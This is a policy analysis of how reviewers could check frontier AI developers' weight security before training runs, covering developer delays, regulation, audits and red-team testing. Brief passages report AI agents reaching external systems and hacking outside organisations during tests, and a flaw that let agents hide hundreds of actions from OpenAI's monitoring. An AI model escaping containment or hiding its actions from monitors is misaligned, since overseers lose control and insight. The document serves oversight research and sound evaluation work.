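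OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The changes included tighter network access, permissions and sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

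Three weeks is long enough to tighten permissions, but not to replace a building or a hardware supply chain. The pause was also partly a response to an OpenAI model reaching external systems during a test, so much of the work concerned containing models rather than preventing theft. For weight security, the main problem is that Astra's weights already existed while some of the work on them fell short of the new requirements. Before training, reviewers could have asked OpenAI what it would do if Astra reached Critical, and required it to have the answer ready.

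Anthropic acted earlier in the process. In November 2026 Amodei announced that it had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, apparently combining the training delay with a separate hold on releases while Anthropic improved its filters against misuse.

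The six-week delay is less than a quarter of RAND's shortest estimate for reaching SL3. It could let Anthropic finish work that was already well advanced, but it couldn't by itself raise a developer from a much lower level. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January, which leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as satisfactory.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It also reports that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month to harden its weights against theft. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, but it doesn't show whether the security will be good enough.

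### Changing the requirement before it applies

A developer can also close a gap by lowering the requirement. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard covers. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

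Anthropic said the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its refusals across many topics. It also said few employees would be able to steal the model. For models that automate research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights.

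The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks because an employee who stole the weights could post them online, which would also give many people an unguarded model. A developer can block a jailbreak after finding it but can't recall weights that have been posted. Anthropic may still be right that such a theft was too unlikely to justify the cost. Because of the change, though, a developer that meets ASL-3 may fall short of RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

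Anthropic changed another requirement on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR assessed. It specified that models wouldn't cross the research threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had proved difficult to define.

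That definition is sensible for tracking self-improvement but poor for deciding how well to protect the weights. A model that greatly speeds up research is valuable to a thief even if the industry is slowing down. A reviewer should judge a run by what a thief could do with the model and ask the developer to justify any requirement it has loosened since its last large run.

### The cost of security and who bears it

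Strong security slows research. Under the ASL-3 plans that Anthropic described in 2024, staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware authentication device and getting an employee's approval. If this took 20 minutes a day from each of 200 researchers, the developer would lose about 67 hours of work a day, or the work of eight full-time researchers. Larger changes also use computing power and engineers' time. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects.

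Developers worry that a competitor with worse security will overtake them in the meantime. This is a weaker argument against weight security than against some other safety measures. A developer that delays a release to make its model safer bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, but one that protects its weights also keeps rivals from stealing them and catching up. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do much of this security work, though not all of it, because most of the harm from a stolen weapons model would fall on other people. Amodei proposes legislation that could stop any developer from training a new model until it had matching safeguards, so that careful companies wouldn't be the only ones held back.

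Smaller developers object to the cost of 262 security controls. Much of that cost is the same for a company of 50 people as for one of 5,000, so the smaller company pays far more relative to its size. Anthropic suggests that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and that one safety analysis could cover a whole category of models.

The reviewer should exempt runs that are very unlikely to reach a dangerous capability, whoever is carrying them out. The exemption should not depend on company size, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if a small company trained it. Most small developers would qualify anyway, since they can't afford a frontier run. A small developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can also afford to protect the resulting model, perhaps by renting computing power from a provider that already has many of the security controls.

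### Models whose weights will be published

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should still protect them until it has tested the model, even if the protection is expensive. The protection will have been largely pointless if the model turns out to be harmless, but the developer doesn't know that before training. If tests at the end show that the model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can hold it back only if nobody has already stolen the weights. The reviewer should therefore set the security level for the case in which the developer cancels the release, and use the same upper-end forecast as for a closed model.

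The developer's release plan also has to be consistent with the security level. If a model needs SL3 because it would be dangerous for a criminal gang to steal it, publishing the weights would give that gang a copy. A developer could still justify publication if the public version lacked the dangerous abilities, even after fine-tuning, or if equally capable models were already available. Before the run, the reviewer should ask which test results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

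A developer that publishes one version of a model may keep other files that still need protection, such as a checkpoint from before it removed dangerous abilities or a larger model that it used to train the public one. The public version needs protection against tampering until its release, because a secret change to the file would reach everyone who downloaded it. The reviewer should therefore also ask how the developer would prove that the published file is the one it tested.

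## What current rules let a reviewer ask for

A developer can refuse to answer most of these questions, because few reviewers have the legal power to demand security information before a run. No European or American rule in force expressly lets a government block or delay training because the developer would protect the weights poorly. Some rules give reviewers information before training, but it is usually about the developer's general practices.

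| Instrument | Who may ask | Security information | Before training? | Power to refuse or delay a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Federal government | Protection of planned runs and of weights | Yes | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | State attorney general | Written security protocol | Yes; protections had to be in place first | No approval step |
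| US AI diffusion rule (dropped May 2025) | Commerce Department | Security of foreign data centres seeking advanced chips | Before export of the chips | Could refuse chips, but not a run |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice (in force) | European Commission | Protection of the model and its infrastructure | Disputed for unreleased models | None over training; can restrict the model in the EU |
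| California SB 53 (in force) | Anyone can read the framework; the state gets incident reports | General practices for securing unreleased weights | Yes, but not about a particular run | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State oversight office | Published framework; incident reports | Yes, but not about a particular run | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Compliance with the law, which includes a duty to protect weights | Only if an annual audit happens to precede the run | None |
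| US voluntary testing framework (August 2026) | Federal testers | Access to the model; any security questions are secret | No; up to 30 days before release | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Auditors and board committees chosen by the companies | Whether internal controls work | Possible, but not required | Only the company itself |

An example with invented dates shows how late some of this information arrives. A developer starts a six-month run on 1 March 2027, produces its first dangerous checkpoint on 1 June and releases the model on 1 November. Federal testers could get the model on 2 October at the earliest, four months after dangerous weights first existed. The first Illinois audit would come in 2028.

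### Three attempts that failed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their plans, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process and the weights. The government could have spotted a weak plan in time, but the order didn't give it the power to stop the run, which a reviewer also needs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

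California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against advanced persistent threats, before they began training. Developers wouldn't have needed anyone's approval to start. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. That is a weak objection to the bill's rules on weight security, because a thief could use a stolen model in high-risk settings even if its developer never did.

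The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, covered exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. It attached security conditions to some of these exports, so the department could have withheld chips from a foreign data centre that protected weights badly. The rule gave the department no comparable control over a training run inside the United States. In May 2025, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

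### The European Union

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail. Developers that sign the Code's security chapter commit to specifying which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, so the requirement roughly resembles RAND's SL3. Signatories can phase in protections as the model becomes more capable, which is compatible with a hold point.

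Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign the Code has to comply in another way. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that developers' wide discretion under such codes could dilute the constraints on AI agents. They also doubt that governments have the technical expertise to supervise them.

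The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. One set of questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with outsiders' security recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the security questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). These questions are the closest current practice comes to a review of weight security, but the Commission didn't tie them to the start of a training run.

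Lawyers and reporters give different accounts of how binding the requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. But requests to model developers come under Article 91, and Mondaq says a developer that ignores one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Euractiv says the Commission must ask again before it can fine a company for not answering.

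If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Its power to inspect premises and interview people comes from the rules on AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, so it may not extend to a training cluster.

The Act may not cover a model still in training. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the same uncertainty arose when the EU began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations during tests.

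Coverage arguably begins earlier. Signatories to the Code commit to protecting models throughout their life. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, and the Act's drafters expected that developers could know this before training ended. The Commission may therefore learn about a run early, even if its power over that run is uncertain.

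The answers about released models are useful on either reading, because a developer probably uses many of the same staff, networks and access rules to protect its next model. A reviewer outside the Commission has no right to see those answers, but can ask the developer for a copy and for a list of what will change for the new run.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. Unreleased weights include checkpoints and models that exist only inside the company. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by accurately describing modest protections.

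SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copies a model's weights but hasn't yet harmed anyone with them, the developer may have nothing to report. A reviewer therefore can't tell from California's incident reports whether a developer has had weights stolen before.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A new state office will oversee them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks, which could give the state better technical advice than a regulator would have alone. The maximum penalty for a first violation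 is $1 million, a third of one percent of the cost of a $300 million training run, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to delay the run.

Under Illinois's SB 315, covered developers must adopt safeguards from 1 January 2027 to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Annual independent compliance audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Huxiu notes that the law explicitly covers the development of models, although its main disclosure duties arise at deployment.

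An Illinois audit could be useful before a later run if the auditor examines the systems that the run will use. But the audit could be almost a year old by then, which is a serious weakness when a developer is moving to a new cluster. The reviewer should ask what has changed since the audit and have someone examine the changes.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, favours cooperation with companies on cybersecurity and asks them to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework by early August but hadn't published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Nobody has to publish the results, and companies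 don't have to take part or say whether they did, though OpenAI says it submitted Astra.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system, though he notes that it isn't publicly clear which models it covers. If companies feel unable to release a model without the government's approval, the voluntary arrangement could bind them in practice. But it would still delay the model's release rather than the training run. Testing what a model can do also doesn't establish whether someone could steal its weights.

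The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to a review of internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* says that the one-page document isn't legally binding, names no agency to supervise it and sets no detailed standards for auditors.

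The accord also seems to concentrate on how models behave. It mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways. An auditor could investigate all of that without asking whether an employee can copy a checkpoint. For the accord to help with weight security, a company would have to include weight theft in the auditor's assignment and schedule the audit before training.

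CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December for some of these commitments. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may obtain more information than either voluntary arrangement. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency's investigation of leading AI companies to compel executives to testify and the companies to produce documents. The testimony and documents could reveal poor security, but the agency is investigating past conduct and has no role in approving future runs.

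Other proposals since October haven't yet changed anyone's powers. On 18 November, California published recommendations for legislation that would set safety and security standards and provide continuing oversight (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tam notes that none of the federal proposals had become law by late November.

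### RAND's four options

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security compliance regimes and draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It proposes four approaches for AI, which differ in how much security they would achieve, how many developers would comply, and how much they would burden the industry.

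Government-enforced standards would provide the most security and compliance, at the highest cost to the industry. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department, and every developer of high-risk general-purpose models would have to register its models and submit a security plan. The institute would review and approve the plans, inspect sites, run its own penetration tests and, if necessary, suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues consider this the best option for defending against nation-states.

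An authorisation scheme for federal suppliers ranks in the middle on all three measures. Developers would need a security authorisation to sell AI to the government, with stricter standards for more sensitive uses. A developer that didn't want federal customers could ignore the scheme. Since the authorisation covers a model's use, a developer could also train the model first and apply later.

Mitch and colleagues give industry-led certification medium-low scores for security and compliance but expect it to be a light burden. A consortium would set the rules, outside auditors would check companies, and a public registry would list those that passed. Companies might take the rules more seriously because they had helped to write them, but they would have a reason to keep them easy to meet. The White House accord has some of these features, including outside auditors, but no certificate that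 a company could lose.

Self-regulation with government help would achieve the least security and compliance of any scheme, and would leave companies free to choose their own practices. Government could share intelligence about attackers and give developers more access to its penetration testers and personnel vetting. Companies can't easily buy this help elsewhere, so it would be worth providing under any of the other schemes too.

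These ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes, not measurements of theft prevented. Mitch and colleagues found that existing regimes work less well when they lack capable leadership, clear requirements, proper verification or enforcement. A new institute with strong legal powers but few people who understand AI clusters could therefore do worse than its rating suggests. Mitch and colleagues also recommend adjusting requirements to a company's risk and capacity, which would help smaller developers.

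Of the four, only government-enforced standards would let a reviewer both approve a security plan and suspend a developer that ignored it. Congress would still have to require approval before the training run starts, not just before the model is released.

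## Attestation, certification, audit and testing as evidence

Until Congress passes such a law, a reviewer has to rely mostly on evidence that the developer produces or pays someone else to produce, and some of this evidence is far stronger than the rest.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What they see | What it can establish | How it fails | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | The developer's managers | Whatever they choose to look at | A named person made a specific claim | The signer is mistaken or lying | At the next relevant change |
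| SOC 2 Type I report | An accounting firm | The developer's description of its system and controls | The controls had a suitable design on one date | The controls may not work in daily use | Almost at once |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | Sampled records from several months | The controls worked during that period | The scope may omit the training cluster | From the end of the period |
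| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | Policies, risk assessments and some practice | The organisation manages security systematically | It reveals little about any one control | After three years, or as soon as the weights move outside its scope |
| Independent audit | An outside party | Non-public evidence of its own choosing | Practice matches the claims in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; deception | Within days or weeks for systems that change fast |
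| Penetration or red-team test | Hired attackers | Whatever they can reach | A way in exists | Too little time or too narrow a scope | At the next significant change |
| Remote attestation | A chip in the machine | The software loaded on that machine | The machine runs the expected software | Flawed software, a stolen key, copies elsewhere | At once, but a machine can repeat it cheaply |

### Signed attestations

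An attestation takes little effort to produce and can cover anything the reviewer asks about. The signer may be lying, but honest mistakes are probably more common. A chief security officer who signs for 2,000 employees is relying on reports from other people, some of whom were repeating what they had heard.

An attestation is more useful if reviewers ask for facts instead of conclusions. "Our weights are secure to SL3" is hard to disprove, but someone could check "On 1 March, 14 people could copy a checkpoint without a second person's approval" against the access system in an afternoon, and the signer knows that it can be checked. A false statement can also lead to an expensive lawsuit, as it has for defence contractors sued over their security scores.

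### What happened when defence contractors scored themselves

The US Defense Department relied on its contractors' word for years. Contractors that held sensitive but unclassified government information had to meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 by 1 January 2018. *A cost-benefit approach to optimizing security precaution adoption* (Barnir, Gandal and colleagues, 2025) reports that few did. It cites a 2022 survey by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, which found that only about half of contractors had submitted a score for their own compliance. Those that had submitted a score had implemented an average of 30% of the requirements.

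The department's scoring method starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each missing requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203. A score of 90 could mean four serious gaps or 20 minor ones, so a reviewer should also ask for the list of missing requirements.

The contractors in the survey exaggerated little, if at all. They had accepted contracts that required all 110 measures, yet when the government asked for a score, many reported a low one. Asking for a specific score revealed more than their agreement to a general obligation. But the rules at that time didn't set a minimum score, so contractors had little to lose by being honest. A developer that needs a good score before it can start a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars has much more reason to exaggerate.

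The department's inspector general also found significant gaps among contractors and inside the department, in a series of reports cited by Barnir and colleagues. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had implemented 70–79% of the requirements on its own systems. None of these figures compares a contractor's own score with an assessor's score for the same systems, so they don't measure how much contractors exaggerate. But they show that a legal deadline and thousands of signed contracts did not produce compliance.

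In a government assessment, outside assessors score the organisation instead of the organisation scoring itself. In December 2019, assessors spent four days at the headquarters of RAND, the organisation behind the security levels, and gave it 106 out of 110. King (2020), the director of the department's assessment centre, told RAND in a letter that it complied with its contractual duty even though it still needed plans to meet three requirements, including one on multifactor authentication. The score applied only to systems that followed one RAND security plan. A developer's assessment will also cover only certain systems, and the reviewer should check that the new training cluster is one of them.

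The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 because of these gaps. CMMC now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment instead of scoring themselves. The department planned to put the requirement into all contracts from October 2025, nearly eight years after the original deadline. AI developers could probably move faster because there are far fewer of them, but a reviewer shouldn't expect a working certification scheme within a year.

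Barnir and colleagues think CMMC demands too much, especially of small companies. They asked six security experts to rate the benefit and cost of each requirement, and found that the best 50 provided 84% of the total value of all 110. This is a reasonable argument for checking the most valuable controls first. But because a thief needs only one way in, it doesn't show that a developer could safely skip the other 60.

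### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Most software companies that sell to large businesses can produce a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls that the company has described. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountants also test samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to 12 months.

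A Type II report is much better evidence than a Type I report, but it can't exist for a cluster that has just opened. Before a run on new machines, the developer may have a Type I report for the new cluster and a Type II report for the old one. The reviewer could use the Type II report to judge whether staff follow the developer's rules, and a technical test to judge the new machines.

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a system for identifying security risks, choosing controls, assigning responsibility and reviewing the results. Certificates last three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation defines the scope and explains which controls it has left out, so two companies with the same certificate can have very different protection.

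Neither document specifies an attacker that the developer should be able to stop, so neither can establish that the developer is at SL3. Both are still useful for finding developers that lack basic security. The reviewer should read the scope first, because it may cover the customer chatbot but leave out the research cluster, or exclude the cloud company that runs the machines. In a Type II report, the list of failed tests is usually more informative than the accountants' overall opinion.

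### Independent audits and the four assurance levels

An auditor who can choose what to examine may discover things that the developer left out of its description. How much the auditor can discover depends on time, access and trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These measure how far an outsider can rely on the auditor's conclusion, so an audit at a high AAL could still conclude that a developer's security is very poor.

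| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors get | What they still have to assume | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Use of the model, some internal documents, a few interviews | The company's statements are true | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, security documents, incident records, interviews across departments | The samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
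| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | No one has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

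The dates are January 2026 forecasts that depend on investment, and Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. At that time they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

Only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception. Suppose, for example, that a developer keeps a copy of the weights on a cluster it never discloses. An AAL-1 auditor relies on the developer's account and never hears of the cluster. An AAL-2 auditor examines real logs, but only from systems the developer has disclosed. AAL-3 auditors track all the developer's computing power and would probably notice a cluster missing from the accounts, unless the developer had tampered with the software that produces the records.

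AAL-4 auditors also check where the records come from. They use tamper-evident logs and hardware proofs, and take sample chips apart to look for modifications. Several teams, independent of one another, inspect sites without warning, and employees can earn rewards for reporting undisclosed computing power. To deceive the auditors, the developer would have to get past all these checks at once. Brundage and colleagues still don't promise certainty, since a developer might find an evasion method that nobody has thought of.

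AAL-1 is too low for weight security because its auditors mostly query a finished model, which can't reveal who is able to copy the weights. AAL-2 is the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues expect to catch basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the developer has to commission it well before the training run.

Whether a reviewer needs more than AAL-2 depends on how likely the developer is to lie. Fraud about weight security seems less likely than fraud about, for example, a model's dangerous behaviour, because the developer also loses if someone steals its model. Carelessness and wishful thinking are more likely, and AAL-2 can catch many of those problems. If the audit has to convince a rival government, AAL-2 won't be enough.

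Auditors can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part they examined. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose public service is well protected but whose weight storage is comparatively exposed. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each one to state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a finding about who can copy checkpoints might lapse when the developer adds a new storage system.

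### Penetration tests and red teams

Testing can show whether a control that an auditor has confirmed exists would stop an attacker. Penetration testers usually look for as many flaws as they can within an agreed set of systems. A red team has a specific goal, such as copying a dummy weight file out of the cluster, and tries whatever route seems most promising.

If the red team gets the file out, the reviewer knows that the protection failed. If it doesn't, the reviewer knows only that this team failed in the time it had. The team may have worked under rules that no thief would follow, such as a ban on bribing employees or entering the building.

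Testers have quickly found serious flaws at both leading American developers. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

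These tests concerned agent monitoring, and nobody was trying to steal weights. But if one or two people can find flaws like these in three weeks, a reviewer who receives a clean report after a short test should ask how hard the testers tried. The report should state the testers' starting access, time and budget, the routes they weren't allowed to use, and how far they got. The reviewer should also ask for a second test after any repair.

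The field has no settled standard for red-team tests, so two developers can both truthfully claim a clean result when one hired two people for a week and the other hired 20 people for six months. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what AI security needs most. In the resulting rankings, specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh for importance.

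### Remote attestation by hardware

Remote attestation lets a reviewer check what software a machine has loaded by relying on a chip's signature instead of a person's word. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip computes cryptographic fingerprints of the software that loads. The reviewer's computer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a secret key. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old answer. The reviewer checks the signature with the manufacturer's help, then compares the fingerprints with those of software that someone has already examined.

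A reviewer could use proofs from hardware attestation to confirm that every machine in a cluster runs software that refuses to export weights without two approvals. The proofs wouldn't reveal a flaw in that software, or a copy of the weights on a machine outside the cluster. Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key and forge the proofs. Each proof describes the machine only at the time of the check, but the machine can produce another a minute later, and no auditor could repeat an audit that quickly.

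Experience with frontier-scale systems is limited. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only at AAL-4. They describe a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used protected areas of Nvidia chips to keep both the model and the evaluators' tests private. The test involved only small systems that weren't in production. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing for models fourth among the most important priorities, which suggests that much of the work remains. For now, a reviewer could ask for remote attestation from the machines that store checkpoints, since there are far fewer of them than training chips.

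### Combining the evidence

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much each kind of evidence might be worth. Before seeing any, a reviewer is 40% confident that a developer meets the required level. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the level is met ÷ chance if it isn't)

If an assessor is 40% confident that a developer's security is good, the odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. If a developer with good security is three times as likely to get a clean audit as one without it, a clean audit raises the odds to 2, which is 67% confidence.

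| Evidence | Chance if level is met | Chance if not | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean attestation alone | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Refusal to attest | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| Clean audit alone | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| Clean audit and clean red-team test, independent | 72% | 3% | 94% |
| Clean audit and clean red-team test, shared blind spot | 72% | 10% | 83% |

A clean attestation is very weak evidence of good security, because most developers with weak security would sign one too. Asking for one is still worthwhile because a refusal is much more informative.

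The red-team test clears 80% of good developers and 10% of weak ones. If its errors are independent of the auditors' errors, both checks clear only 3% of weak developers (30% of 10%), and the reviewer ends up 94% confident that a developer who passes both is good. But both checks may miss the same weakness. If the auditors also clear every weak developer that the red team clears, both checks clear 10% of weak developers, and the reviewer's confidence is only 83%.

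The reviewer's confidence could be lower still if both contracts exclude the same thing. Suppose neither the auditors nor the red team may look at the backup site, and one weak developer in five has its only serious flaw there. Both checks would find those developers as clean as good ones, and the reviewer's confidence after two clean results would be only about 74%. A third check with the same exclusion wouldn't help much. Giving the red team a list of everything the auditors didn't examine would be better.

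### Outside staff inside the developer

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators work in their offices for weeks or months. An evaluator working on site can see whether staff follow the written rules, and can examine a new cluster without negotiating a new contract.

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can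 then describe what kind of information is missing and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Mint reports that Anthropic staff aren't supposed to share model architectures with METR at all, because the company thinks these designs are especially likely to leak. This exclusion doesn't matter much for a review of weight security, because a reviewer needs to know who can copy the file, which usually doesn't require knowing how the model works. The exception is the file's size, which a reviewer needs to judge an egress cap.

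However, six people can't look at everything. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. METR's task is also broad, since it is to assess risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices generally. Unless someone assigns a few of them to weight storage, they may never examine it.

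OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood was much more restrictive. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had. A reviewer who reads such a summary can't tell whether a topic is missing because the evaluators found no problems, because they didn't examine it, or because the developer removed it, and should ask for the full report.

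In November OpenAI announced further pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. They will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. None of the four pilots is a review of how OpenAI protects its weights.

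Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of that promise, since evaluators can't use the company's internal chat system and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to attest, which puts some pressure on OpenAI, but the public might still learn of an interview about lax security only through a note that an attestation was unavailable.

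Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn after an investigation into leaks to an outside researcher. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, according to Mint. A developer has to stop leaks, including leaks about its security, and a written list of what employees may tell an auditor would help it do so while protecting those who answer honestly.

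### Who chooses and pays the auditor

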